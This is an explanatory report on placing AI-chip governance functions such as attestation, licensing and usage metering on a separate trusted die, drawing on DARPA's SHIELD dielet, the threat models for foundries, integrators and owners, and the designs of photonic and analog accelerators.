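# Putting AI chip governance functions on a separate trusted die

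## Why the governance functions might go on a separate die

AI accelerators are chips designed for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed adding governance circuits that let an outsider verify what a chip is and what it has been running, or that stop the chip unless someone with authority has recently approved its use. Most proposals put these circuits inside the accelerator. They could instead go on a second, much smaller piece of silicon, made in a factory the outsider trusts and sealed into the same package as the accelerator. There seems to be no public example of a complete package of this kind, so the evidence comes from related hardware, such as the 100-micrometre authentication chip of SHIELD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and from security research on processors that combine several pieces of silicon.

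*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for on-chip governance from the weakness of export controls. Controls on AI chips must be broad to work, which hurts American chip firms and risks alienating partner countries, and smugglers already get around them. If a chip needed a permission that expires, a smuggled one would lose much of its value, and a government could aim its rules at particular users instead of whole countries. The same circuits might later support an international agreement by letting a developer prove how large a training run was. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that hardware is a good point of control because a chip is a physical object in one place, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. High-end data-centre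 AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them need not affect much else.

The governance functions exist, but mostly not in versions that would survive a determined attacker. According to CNAS, commercial chips already include much of the functionality, and leading firms would need 18 months to four years to finish the rest, mostly to protect the circuits against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 governance mechanisms for feasibility, is more cautious but compatible with that assessment. It lists on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

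### Attestation and licensing

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity, configuration or workload. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the usual terms. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. Here the attester is the AI hardware, and the relying party might be a regulator, an exporter or another state.

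Suppose a regulator wants to know how much computation an accelerator did last month. O'Gara and colleagues describe a procedure in which the chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the chip, and the regulator gets the public key before any measurement starts. A meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip signs the count with its private key. The regulator can then use the public key to check that the count came from that chip and that nobody altered it. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has some of the features this requires. Ansari lists keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that checks the firmware's signature, and attestation reports that a protected area of the server's main processor verifies.

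A valid signature doesn't show that the count was right. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if someone corrupts a security module's inputs, nobody can trust its outputs, even when the module itself works perfectly. On a single die, a wire inside the chip connects the meter to the signing circuit. With two dies, the meter may be on a die from a factory that the relying party does not trust, and the trusted die will produce a valid signature for whatever number it receives.

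Licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a current, cryptographically checked permission. It needs a licence, a meter and some way of throttling the chip. Take an accelerator whose exporter sells it with permission for a fixed number of clock cycles. The exporter writes a licence that states the allowance, the identity number of the chip and a serial number, and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. It accepts the licence only if

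- the signature is valid, which stops the owner from forging licences;
- the identity number matches, which stops the owner from using one licence on many chips;
- the serial number is higher than that of the last licence, which stops the owner from using an old one again.

The meter then counts down, and when it reaches zero, the chip slows or stops until a new licence arrives. In a RAND proposal that Ansari reports, the accelerator drops to 1% of its performance. Intel On Demand is a similar commercial scheme that sells customers licences to unlock functions already in their processors. It shows that a company can run such a scheme, but offers little evidence about how well one would hold up against a state.

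Both functions rest on a root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour all the other security checks assume. The glossary entry *roots of trust*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these components as highly reliable hardware, firmware and software that perform specific security functions. They must be secure by design because the rest of the system relies on them without checking them. In the licensing example, the root of trust includes the stored public key and the circuit that checks signatures against it. An owner who can replace that key can issue their own licences.

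### Dies, foundries and packages

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It builds many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon or another material, which is then cut into dies. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, such as 65 nm or 14 nm. A smaller number generally means smaller transistors and a more expensive factory. A package is the housing that protects one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies inside one package, and the integrator is the company that puts them together.

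There are three common ways to join dies. The integrator can mount them side by side on the package's base layer, which is cheap but limits how many wires can run between them. It can also mount them side by side on an interposer, an intermediate layer with much finer wiring. Some interposers contain only wires, while active interposers also contain transistors and can do some processing. The third way is to stack one die on top of another, which gives the shortest connections. *ToSHI*, a survey of security risks in multi-die packages by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, notes that stacking also traps heat.

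All of these methods allow the dies to differ. Vashistha and colleagues give the example of a 14 nm memory die from one foundry beside a 22 nm processor die from another, and the materials can differ too, as long as they do not disrupt the rest of the system. A small digital security die could therefore sit next to a compute die that multiplies using light.

### The case for a second die

Building governance circuits into the accelerator works best when the accelerator is a large digital chip from a foundry that everyone involved trusts. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which a licence-checking block uses about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks that number is tight once designers add defences against physical attack. Petrie would spread thousands of these blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, so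 that disabling one of them would achieve nothing.

Other kinds of compute die may have no security processor, or none that the relying party can trust. An analog die computes with continuous quantities such as electric currents, and a photonic die computes with light. A security processor needs digital logic, a source of random numbers and memory that keeps a secret key when the power is off. A manufacturing process tuned for optical components may offer little of this, and the designer of an analog array has good reason to use the area for arithmetic instead. Such dies therefore probably often lack a security processor, though this is an inference from what the processes are for, and a survey of actual products might find exceptions. Older digital processes can support security circuits, which bank card makers have built on them for decades, so the problem there is more likely to be the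 foundry. A relying party that does not trust the foundry that makes the compute die has no reason to trust a security processor that the same foundry makes on the same silicon. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of existing hardware security in general, saying that most of it sits inside silicon that the system's designer may not be able to trust.

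A separate die would let the relying party choose the factory that makes it. Checking signatures does not need the newest transistors, so older factories are options too. Williams and colleagues consider it highly realistic to commission a fully trusted domestic factory at 65 or 90 nm. They are discussing an active interposer, but the same reasoning should hold for a small die.

A separate die could also be reused. A circuit block designed for one manufacturing process does not move easily to another. Vashistha and colleagues give the example of a designer who buys a block for 40 nm and cannot simply use it in a 14 nm chip. A built-in security processor would therefore need new layout and testing for every compute process, and a photonic process might not be able to make it at all. A separate die needs designing and checking only once, and integrators could then place it beside many compute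 dies. DARPA's CHIPS programme pursued this kind of modular reuse for military electronics. Reuse could become more valuable for governance as more companies design their own chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's most common chips, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have chip design projects. They also note that small, discrete security modules are less likely to contain hidden flaws, and that engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that a simple design behaves as intended.

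A separate die concentrates the whole governance function in one place, which makes it easier to remove than Petrie's scattered blocks. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposal for an auxiliary processor that supervises the AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure, involve the same trade-off. A separate die also has less access to what happens inside the AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues say a security component outside the chip would have a clear trust boundary and would not slow the chip down, but they do not know how much of the chip's internal state it would need to read. A few activity counters might be enough, or it might need access to the accelerator's memory, which would expose more of the owner's secrets and give attackers more to target. Williams and colleagues raise a similar objection to security chiplets, which can observe only the traffic that reaches them.

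CNAS expects a few allied countries to be able to require governance circuits in all cutting-edge AI chips, because the supply chain is in those countries. They would have less leverage over makers of less advanced compute dies, a political difficulty that better engineering would not remove. Those makers would probably attach a trusted die only in return for something, such as access to a market or another state's acceptance of the same terms.

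### Three adversaries

The foundry that makes the compute die receives the complete layout and can change it. Security engineers call a malicious change like this a hardware Trojan. Vashistha and colleagues list leaked encryption keys, denial of service and biased neural networks among its possible effects. A Trojan aimed at governance functions could be simpler, and might make an activity counter run slow or keep the compute die running after the trusted die has signaled it to stop.

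An integrator controls what the package contains, so it could replace the trusted die with a counterfeit or add wiring that lets data bypass the trusted die. Researchers disagree about how far to trust integrators. In their threat model for chiplets, Vashistha and colleagues trust the company that designs the package because it is responsible for the package's security, though elsewhere they list assembly firms as potentially untrusted. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *AuthenTree*, a scheme for authenticating chiplets, argue that integrators can't be presumed fully trustworthy, since an integrator could clone or manipulate the data that identifies each die. Inspection after assembly gives limited protection because the most reliable methods destroy the package, so inspectors use them only on random samples.

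The owner has the finished hardware in a private building for years. Ansari lists attacks an owner could try there: disturbing the supply voltage at the moment the chip checks a licence, inferring keys from power consumption, probing wires, or rewiring the circuit with a focused ion beam. How far an owner goes depends on the consequences of being caught. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish owners who spend little and are very afraid of being caught, owners who spend heavily but still want to hide the tampering, and owners who do not care who finds out.

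These adversaries may be on the same side. Ansari argues that even a state would struggle to modify thousands of finished chips one at a time, and that its more serious option is to insert a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, so that it appears in the whole production run. A state that runs its own compute foundry and owns the resulting accelerators has that option from the start. This is probably the hardest case for the trusted die, because people who want it to fail may have made the silicon beside it.

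Most research on chip security aims to defend the owner of a system, or the company that builds it, against a dishonest supplier. Williams and colleagues, for example, consider an attacker who slips a malicious modification into a chiplet, and they propose monitors in the interposer to block its forbidden memory requests. The operator of that machine wants the monitors to work. Vashistha and colleagues do include a hostile end user, but one who wants to steal secrets or make counterfeits. Under governance, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, the users could be the attackers. An owner who wants to exceed a limit on computation would welcome a compute die that under-reports its work, and would ignore any alarm that only the owner can see. Existing commercial protections do not solve this problem because, as CNAS notes, their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker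 with physical access. A defence against a malicious foundry therefore works for governance only if it still works when the owner is helping the foundry.

Putting the functions on a separate die gives such an owner a boundary to attack. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may exploit the interfaces between components by taking a system apart and reassembling it, leaving every chip intact. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-centre use. For a package with a trusted die, this raises two questions. Can the relying party trust that the trusted die is connected to the right compute die and receives true information from it? And does the compute die still work if somebody disconnects the trusted die?

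## The SHIELD dielet and what it proves

SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) is probably the closest precedent for a security die that shares a package with another company's chip. DARPA announced the programme in 2014 to keep counterfeit parts out of military equipment. Its contractors built working dielets, and one contractor put a dielet inside the package of a commercial chip. An inspector can use the dielet to check whether the supplier registered the package, but the dielet cannot detect what the chip beside it is computing or stop the computation.

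### Goals and designs

Electronic parts for the US military pass through many hands. Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, in *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, describe a component of the Joint Strike Fighter that changes hands 15 times before its final installation. At any of those points a dealer could substitute a fake. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), the announcement of the programme, lists six threats that SHIELD should defeat:

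- used parts that dealers sell as new;
- extra copies that a factory makes without a licence;
- parts that failed testing;
- parts with false quality or date markings;
- clones, including clones with hidden functions;
- parts that someone has secretly repackaged for an unauthorised use.

The list does not include genuine parts in which the foundry has hidden a malicious circuit, although such circuits are one of the main worries about an untrusted compute die.

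DARPA wanted a die of 100 by 100 micrometres, with a full encryption engine and sensors to detect tampering, for less than one cent. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) gives a budget of up to 100,000 transistors and less than 50 microwatts of power. Petrie's licence-checking block has about 40,000 transistors, so it would fit on a dielet by transistor count alone.

SHIELD was a four-year, $50 million programme, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics*. ExecutiveBiz reported that the defence company Northrop Grumman received $12.3 million of it. IndustryTap reported $6.8 million for the research institute SRI International and $4.1 million for Draper, an engineering laboratory that worked on the tamper protection.

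SRI and Northrop Grumman each designed a complete dielet. SRI's is 30 micrometres thick and was made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, in a 28 nm process. SRI placed it in the package of a Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Northrop Grumman's dielet is 20 micrometres thick, and its paper *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”* gives the process as 14 nm. *IFTLE 363 IMAPS 2017 Part 4* (Garrou, 2017) names GlobalFoundries as the manufacturer.

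SHIELD is weaker evidence for a die from a trusted factory than it first appears. SRI's dielet came from a commercial foundry with customers worldwide, not a trusted fab. SRI relied on secret keys that it loaded into each dielet after the circuits were finished. Those keys aren't in the layout, so a foundry can't read them from it. But the foundry could still alter the circuits to leak the keys later, and whoever runs the key-loading equipment could copy them.

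### Cost and insertion

The dielet was tiny mostly to make it cheap. Garrou reports about 4 million dielets on a 300-millimetre wafer, so at one cent each a wafer sells for about $40,000. That has to cover manufacturing, thinning, testing, loading the keys and cutting. Serge Leef, who ran SHIELD in its final stages, said in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that existing security devices started at 25 cents.

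Putting the dielet into a package may cost more than the dielet itself. DARPA's researchers made dummy dielets to practise cutting, sorting and placing them. Garrou describes picking up and placing dielets as "challenging", though Northrop Grumman's team developed a technique for it. SRI's approach was to put the dielet in a small recess in the package or glue it to the surface of a finished chip with epoxy.

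Under SRI's proposed business model, the chip's manufacturer would ship its packaged chips to a SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and send the chips on to a distributor or equipment maker. The dielet can authenticate the part only from installation onward. If somebody had swapped or altered the chip on its way to the facility, the facility would install a valid dielet on a bad part unless it tested the part first.

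A governance die wouldn't need to meet the dielet's cost target. Data-centre accelerators sell for thousands of dollars or more, so the trusted die could be much larger and cost hundreds of times as much as a dielet without noticeably changing the product's price. The extra area could hold more tamper protection and a wired connection to the compute die.

### How an authentication works

The supplier has to enrol a dielet before anyone can check it. Kane, Braun and colleagues explain in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics* that SRI writes a 256-bit secret key and a 64-bit identity number into the dielet's permanent memory at wafer probe, the electrical test before cutting, and registers the dielet with a remote server. According to Design & Reuse, Northrop Grumman's dielet has 320 bits of write-once memory for its identity and key, the same total as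 SRI's. Leef told AFCEA that the identity instead comes from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns small manufacturing variations into a device-specific value. He may have been describing an additional feature or a later version. He also said that the server records which part each dielet belongs to.

An authentication then goes as follows:

1. An inspector holds a probe within about half a millimetre of the dielet. The dielet has no battery, and draws its power from the probe's radio field.
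2. The probe reads the dielet's identity number, and a phone or tablet sends the number to the server.
3. The server sends back a challenge, a number that should be different every time.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the result, together with the readings of any tamper sensors it has.
5. The server encrypts the same challenge with its own copy of the key and compares the two results. It also checks whether the sensor readings suggest tampering.

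A counterfeiter who copies only the identity number fails at the fifth step. One who replays an old reply also fails there, because the challenge has changed. Both SHIELD designs depend on keeping the key secret. SRI encrypts with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, and nobody has published a practical way to recover an AES key from challenges and replies.

Bernstein and colleagues report that a complete transaction with SRI's dielet takes one to two seconds, including internet delay. Almost all of that time probably comes from the phone, the network and the server rather than the radio link. On a slow link that carries, say, 6.25 kbit/s to the dielet and 125 kbit/s back, a 128-bit challenge would take 128 ÷ 6,250 = 0.0205 seconds and a 128-bit reply 128 ÷ 125,000 = 0.001 seconds, or about 21.5 milliseconds together.

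Power is a tighter constraint than speed. *RF and Acoustic methods for Power & Communication*, by Gong, Gao and colleagues, describes a three-coil system they built that loses 27 decibels across 500 micrometres, so about 0.2% of the power arrives. To give the dielet 50 microwatts, the probe would have to send about 25 milliwatts, plus enough to cover the losses in converting to direct current. The paper also describes a range extender that loses 42 decibels over 10 centimetres, which would raise the transmitted power to about 0.8 watts. Radio doesn't suit metal packages, so the same project developed an ultrasound link and tested it through plastic cases. Many accelerators sit under a metal lid and a heat sink, so an inspector would probably have to remove the cooling to read a dielet underneath, unless the integrator put it at an exposed edge.

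Two features of the protocol would cause trouble if a regulator used it to check on an owner who wants to cheat. The first is that the dielet and the server share a secret key, instead of using the public-key signatures that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Anyone who can check the dielet's reply must hold the key, and can therefore also forge a reply. This doesn't matter when a supplier is checking its own parts, but it would matter a great deal between two states that distrust each other. Whichever state ran the server could invent replies from the other's chips, and a third country could not tell who was lying.

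A correct reply also doesn't show where the dielet is. Scientific American writes that the system would check the dielet's GPS location, but a die with no power between readings can hardly find its own position, so the location presumably comes from the phone. Under SHIELD, the person holding the probe is usually a buyer who wants to know the truth. But a data centre owner holding the probe could keep genuine dielets in a drawer and forward the server's challenges to them. An inspector would therefore need to bring their own probe and put it on the right package.

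### What the heat sensor adds

An authentic reply would prove little about a package if somebody could move the dielet to another package. A smuggler might buy a registered accelerator and move its dielet to an unregistered one. The key would still be correct, so the server would accept the reply. To protect against this, SHIELD has to rely on the dielet's physical behaviour, in particular on sensors that record what happened while the power was off.

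Removing a chip from a circuit board usually takes a lot of heat, so exposure to heat is a useful sign that someone may have removed it. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) describes a thin film that Sandia National Laboratories made for Northrop Grumman's dielet, which should detect temperatures of at least 220 °C. Such heat permanently changes the film's electrical resistance, and the next reading reveals the change and possibly how many times it happened. Freifeld and Chaparala present another design, from Draper, in *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*. It stores electric charge on an isolated conductor, and heat lets some of the charge escape. They exposed the sensor to several rounds of factory soldering heat, each with about 90 seconds above 200 °C, and measured the remaining voltage after each one.

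Suppose a legitimate accelerator goes through this heating once, when its maker solders it to a board. The server can store the voltage it expects after one round. If a smuggler then heats the package to remove the dielet, and again to put it into another package, the voltage will be lower than expected. The sensor should also help if the smuggler leaves the dielet in place and melts the solder under the compute die to replace that die, because the dielet in the same package gets hot too.

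The comparison works only if the server has an accurate figure for how much heat the package should have been exposed to. A legitimate repair could involve the same temperatures as a theft. If the server allows for two repairs, a smuggler can use that allowance. The sensor also can't distinguish heat from radiation. Freifeld and Chaparala found that an X-ray dose of 700 rad shifts the voltage about as much as one round of soldering. The sensitivity to X-rays was deliberate, because counterfeiters use them to study chips, and a detailed three-dimensional scan typically delivers about 20,000 rad. A metal lid could block some of that dose. In their test, a quarter of a millimetre of Kovar, an alloy common in chip packages, would have stopped all of it.

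A sensor next to an accelerator would also have to withstand years of heat from normal operation. Draper designed its sensor to stop losing charge below a certain energy, so ordinary surroundings should not drain it. But its published test covers only short periods above 200 °C, and an AI accelerator may run far above room temperature almost continuously, so a governance die would need a longer test under those conditions.

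Someone could avoid the heat sensor by cutting the dielet out cold or dissolving the material around it, so Draper made the dielet fragile. It etched a pattern into the back of the die that leaves the silicon only 3 micrometres thick in some places. Prying or dissolving the die out should then break it, or bend it enough that its circuits stop working. But the dielet also has to survive being put into the package. Draper made and tested many versions to check its computer models, and some of the patterns made the die stronger. Those tests support the models, but they are weaker evidence of whether a skilled attacker with time and spare packages could get a dielet out in one piece.

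It is also unclear which dielets had these protections. SRI's published descriptions of its dielet include no tamper sensor, although DARPA's programme as a whole developed several. DARPA's account of the protocol does not specify whether the encryption covers the sensor readings. Governance would require the encryption to cover them, because an owner who controlled the phone could otherwise replace a suspicious reading with a normal one.

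*A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a circuits conference paper, describes a more direct attempt to solve the problem of moved tags. The tag's fingerprint is the way very high-frequency radio waves scatter where the chip meets the item. If the tag moves to a different item, the surface between them changes, and the fingerprint should change too. This ties a tag to an object without relying on the attacker to use heat, and something similar might tie a trusted die to its package.

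### Why the dielet cannot meter, license or stop its host

DARPA specified that there would be "no electrical connection" between the dielet and the host. This was sensible for an anti-counterfeiting tag, because a manufacturer could add one without redesigning its chip, and a broken dielet could not damage the product. But without a connection, the dielet receives no clock cycle counts, memory traffic records or other data about the host's work, so it could not sign a meaningful report on the accelerator's activity.

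Licensing fails for the same reason. The dielet has no wire to slow or stop the accelerator when the licence runs out. DARPA required that the dielet leave the host's design and reliability unchanged, so an accelerator whose dielet has shattered will go on computing as before. Speed is probably not an obstacle, since at the assumed rate of 6.25 kbit/s a 1,000-bit licence would reach the dielet in 0.16 seconds. A modified dielet might also have enough transistors to check the licence.

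The dielet also lacks continuous power. It is off between readings, when only its passive sensors can record anything. Even if it were wired to the host, it could not keep a running count of operations unless the package also powered it. A governance die would need power from the package and a wired data link to the compute die, and the two dies would need to authenticate each other over that link.

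SHIELD's method could help an inspector keep a register of chips. For example, an agreement might allow a data centre to hold 10,000 listed accelerators. An inspector could visit with a probe, check that each package has an authentic dielet and look for signs of heat. At two seconds each, the readings would take about five and a half hours, and reaching every chip would take much longer. The inspection would show whether the owner had sold a listed accelerator and replaced it with an unlisted one, but not whether there were unlisted accelerators in another building or what the listed ones had been training.

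Bernstein and colleagues go further in their slides, proposing that SHIELD could "ensure trusted components from an untrusted fab". Manufacturers would attach dielets to blank wafers and to the masks that print the circuits, check the dielets whenever the wafers or masks change hands, and store the results of on-chip tests in a shared ledger. They might also build the dielet's circuits directly into unused areas of the host chip. These checks and records could expose swapped wafers or masks, but they would be much less useful against a foundry that keeps the right wafer and changes the circuit on it, particularly if the change stays inactive during testing. The slides include no experiments to support these proposals.

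### What became of SHIELD

The contractors expected SHIELD to reach the market quickly. RFID Global Solution's *RFID Global Delivers Supply Chain Innovation for DARPA's SHIELD Program* (2016) promised a commercial release in 2019. RFID Journal reported that Northrop Grumman planned to demonstrate the basic functions by July 2016, then finish a complete dielet and deliver 1,000 of them by January 2018. In the last year, the company would insert dielets into real products and mix counterfeits into a supply chain to test whether the system detected them. Production could then begin in 2019.

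SRI showed a successful authentication and a dielet in an FPGA package, and Bernstein told Scientific American that the prototypes from both companies met most of DARPA's criteria. In 2019, however, Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* still described two prototypes as under test and one cent as a target price. Around the same time, Leef told AFCEA that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, which generally means that a prototype has worked in a realistic environment. He was looking for partners to take it further and discussing licences with semiconductor companies. A large defence contractor was considering it for tracking parts, and a major new military platform was another possibility.

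Nothing public suggests that any of these plans led to regular use. DARPA now lists the programme as complete and names no product or military system that uses the dielets. Defence organisations could be using them without announcing it, but a tag for the worldwide electronics supply chain would be hard to use widely in secret. The results of the planned trial with deliberate counterfeits also seem not to have been published, which leaves the most important question about SHIELD's security unanswered.

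DARPA's next programme in this area, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), puts the security functions inside the main chip rather than on a separate dielet, though Leef described it as building on SHIELD. Its software would generate a security section automatically and let designers choose how much area, power and speed to give up for it. AISS also covers more attacks than SHIELD, including malicious circuits and the theft of secrets from a chip's emissions. A built-in section can have the wires and power that the dielet lacks if the chip's designer cooperates and the manufacturing process can produce digital security circuits.

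## What analog, photonic and older-process compute dies need from other chips

The SHIELD dielet has no wires to its host, so it cannot meter or stop the host's work. A governance die would have wires, but the signals they could usefully carry depend on which jobs the compute die leaves to other chips. In the photonic accelerators companies have built so far, a second die holds the memory and control logic. IBM's analog electronic chip handles most of the storage and control on the compute die, and an ordinary digital accelerator can handle all of it there, even on an older process.

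### Multiplying with light or current

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying matrices by vectors. The matrix holds weights, the numbers the network learned in training, and the vector holds the data passing through the network. For each output, the accelerator multiplies every input by a weight and adds the products. A 64 × 64 matrix has 4,096 weights, so each vector of 64 inputs takes 4,096 multiplications.

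A photonic die can multiply by setting a beam's brightness to the input and sending the beam through a component whose transparency represents the weight. The output light is the product, and a detector receiving several such beams adds them up. In an analog electronic die, the weight is the conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current proportional to the weight, and a shared wire adds the currents from many cells. The results are a little noisy, but Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that neural networks tolerate low precision well.

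Memory and software are digital, so the accelerator needs a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) to turn each input into a voltage and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) to turn each result back into a number. Zhu and colleagues argue that converters, memory and laser power largely determine how fast and efficient a photonic accelerator is in practice. Speed records for the optical part alone are therefore a poor guide to the performance of a complete machine.

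A 64 × 64 matrix needs 64 DACs and 64 ADCs. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a converter uses about 15 femtojoules per conversion for each level it can distinguish. An 8-bit converter distinguishes 256 levels, so at a billion conversions a second it draws about 3.8 milliwatts. Every extra bit doubles this. Each output also needs an amplifier, which draws about 30 milliwatts. The 64 channels, each with a DAC, an ADC and an amplifier, would together draw about 2.4 watts and take up 11.5 square millimetres. These circuits are made of transistors, so a designer whose photonic process makes poor transistors has good reason to put the circuits on another die.

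### One multiplication in PACE

PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine) is a photonic accelerator that the company Lightelligence released in 2021. It has two dies. Wheeler (2022), in *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute*, describes an electronic die on top of a photonic one, and the company says that they come from different manufacturing processes. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, the product page, explains how a multiplication moves between them:

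1. The electronic die reads the input vector from its own memory.
2. DACs on the electronic die turn the inputs into voltages.
3. The voltages cross to the photonic die through microbumps, tiny solder connections between the dies, and set the brightness of 64 light signals.
4. The light passes through a 64 × 64 array that applies the weights, and detectors turn the light that comes out into electric currents.
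5. The currents cross back to the electronic die, which amplifies them and converts them into numbers.

The light comes from an external laser through optical fibres. Yole Group's *Optical chip solves hardest math problems faster than GPUs* reports that the electronic die contains the logic that controls data flow and external communication, and that thousands of connections link the two dies. The inputs and outputs account for only 128 signals, so many of the other connections probably set the 4,096 weights, which would mean the electronic die controls the weights too.

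Light takes 150 picoseconds to cross the optical array. The whole operation takes about 3 nanoseconds, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review of the field. Crossing the array therefore accounts for about 5% of the delay, and most of the rest presumably comes from the electronic die.

PACE is much less precise than a typical AI accelerator. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that each input is a single bit, light or dark. The electronic die compares each result with an 8-bit threshold to produce a new bit, and the new vector goes through the array again. Lightelligence demonstrated this on the Ising problem, the problem of finding the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting magnets that each point up or down. Its procedure repeats the multiplication 5,000 times and sends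 the results to the electronic die each time.

Dumé writes that PACE solves an Ising problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processors. Five nanoseconds is more likely the time for one multiplication, as Yole Group reports. At that speed, 5,000 repetitions would take about 25 microseconds. Wheeler reports a lower figure from the company, 117 times the speed of one consumer graphics card.

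Lightelligence (2026) says that its newer card, Tianshu, has a 128 × 128 matrix and an on-card light source. Tianshu appears to be the product that Lightelligence's *Company Profile* calls PACE 2, which has more than 40,000 photonic devices. The company describes it as the first use of its technology on complex commercial models.

### Lightmatter's machines

The American company Lightmatter has described two photonic processors that divide the work differently. *Silicon Photonics for Artificial Intelligence Acceleration* (Ramey, 2020) presents the first, Mars, which has a 90 nm photonic die of 150 square millimetres and a 14 nm electronic die of 50 square millimetres. The electronic die stores the weights and data, schedules the work, and computes the nonlinear functions applied between a neural network's multiplications. The photonic die handles 8-bit numbers and can take a new 64-number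 vector every nanosecond, or about 8 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately.

Mars loads a weight by placing an electric charge beside a waveguide, a channel that carries light. The charge bends the waveguide slightly, which changes how the light waves combine at the output. The charge stays in place, so holding a weight takes almost no power. Many other designs use small heaters instead. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that each heater draws 25 milliwatts in a comparable layout, so 4,096 of them would draw about 100 watts just to hold the weights.

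In 2025 Lightmatter described a much larger processor with six dies in one package. Four are photonic cores with 128 × 128 matrices, and two are 12 nm control dies. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 trillion operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. The processor ran standard image-recognition and language models without retraining, with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It still needs a conventional computer to host it. One server holds up to eight of these processors and two Intel host processors.

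Dumé's account suggests that each photonic core also contains the analog and mixed-signal circuits that operate it. If so, the converters are on the compute die, and the dies exchange digital numbers instead of voltages. Another chip could copy or inspect those numbers much more easily than the thousands of analog signals in PACE.

Lightmatter's number format requires the analog and digital parts to work closely together. The processor divides the weights and inputs into blocks and scales each block by its largest value, so that small numbers aren't lost next to large ones. After the analog multiplication, an amplifier boosts the result before it reaches the ADC, and digital circuits then divide by the same gain. Suppose the ADC can output only whole numbers from −128 to 127. Without amplification, a result of 0.4 would become 0. With a gain of 4, it becomes 1.6, which the ADC rounds to 2,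 and dividing by 4 gives 0.5. But a result of 40 would become 160, outside the ADC's range, so the gain has to suit the data. The reported 16-bit format therefore describes the inputs and outputs, and the analog step is less precise.

Photonic components are also sensitive to temperature. Lightmatter says it needed dedicated circuits to control and stabilise each of roughly a million photonic elements. A separate die could hold the target settings, but the circuits that make the constant small corrections probably have to be close to the components.

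Published accounts disagree about how much of the arithmetic is optical. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* describes the cores as networks of interferometers, which multiply optically. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues say that light only distributes the inputs and that electronic circuits apply the weights and add the results. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* also describes Lightmatter's and Lightelligence's machines as adding electronically. In either case, an electronic circuit has to supply Lightmatter's weights, which start out as digital numbers.

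It is unclear how many photonic compute dies there will be to govern. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that Lightmatter's recent products mostly use light to connect chips, not to compute. Lightmatter presents the 2025 processor as forward-looking research.

### One multiplication in IBM's HERMES

An analog electronic accelerator can work with far less support from other dies. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes IBM's HERMES, a single 14 nm die measuring 12 by 12 millimetres. Each of its 64 cores holds a 256 × 256 matrix, about 4.2 million weights in total. IBM buys wafers that already have transistors and adds the memory cells itself, so two factories contribute to the die.

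HERMES has to write its weights before it can multiply. Each weight uses four cells of a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. A controller in each core sends a current pulse through a cell, reads the new conductance and adjusts the next pulse, repeating this up to 30 times. Thirty rounds for a whole core would take tens of milliseconds at the published pulse lengths, while a multiplication takes less than a microsecond. The weights survive without power, so no other chip has to reload them at each start.

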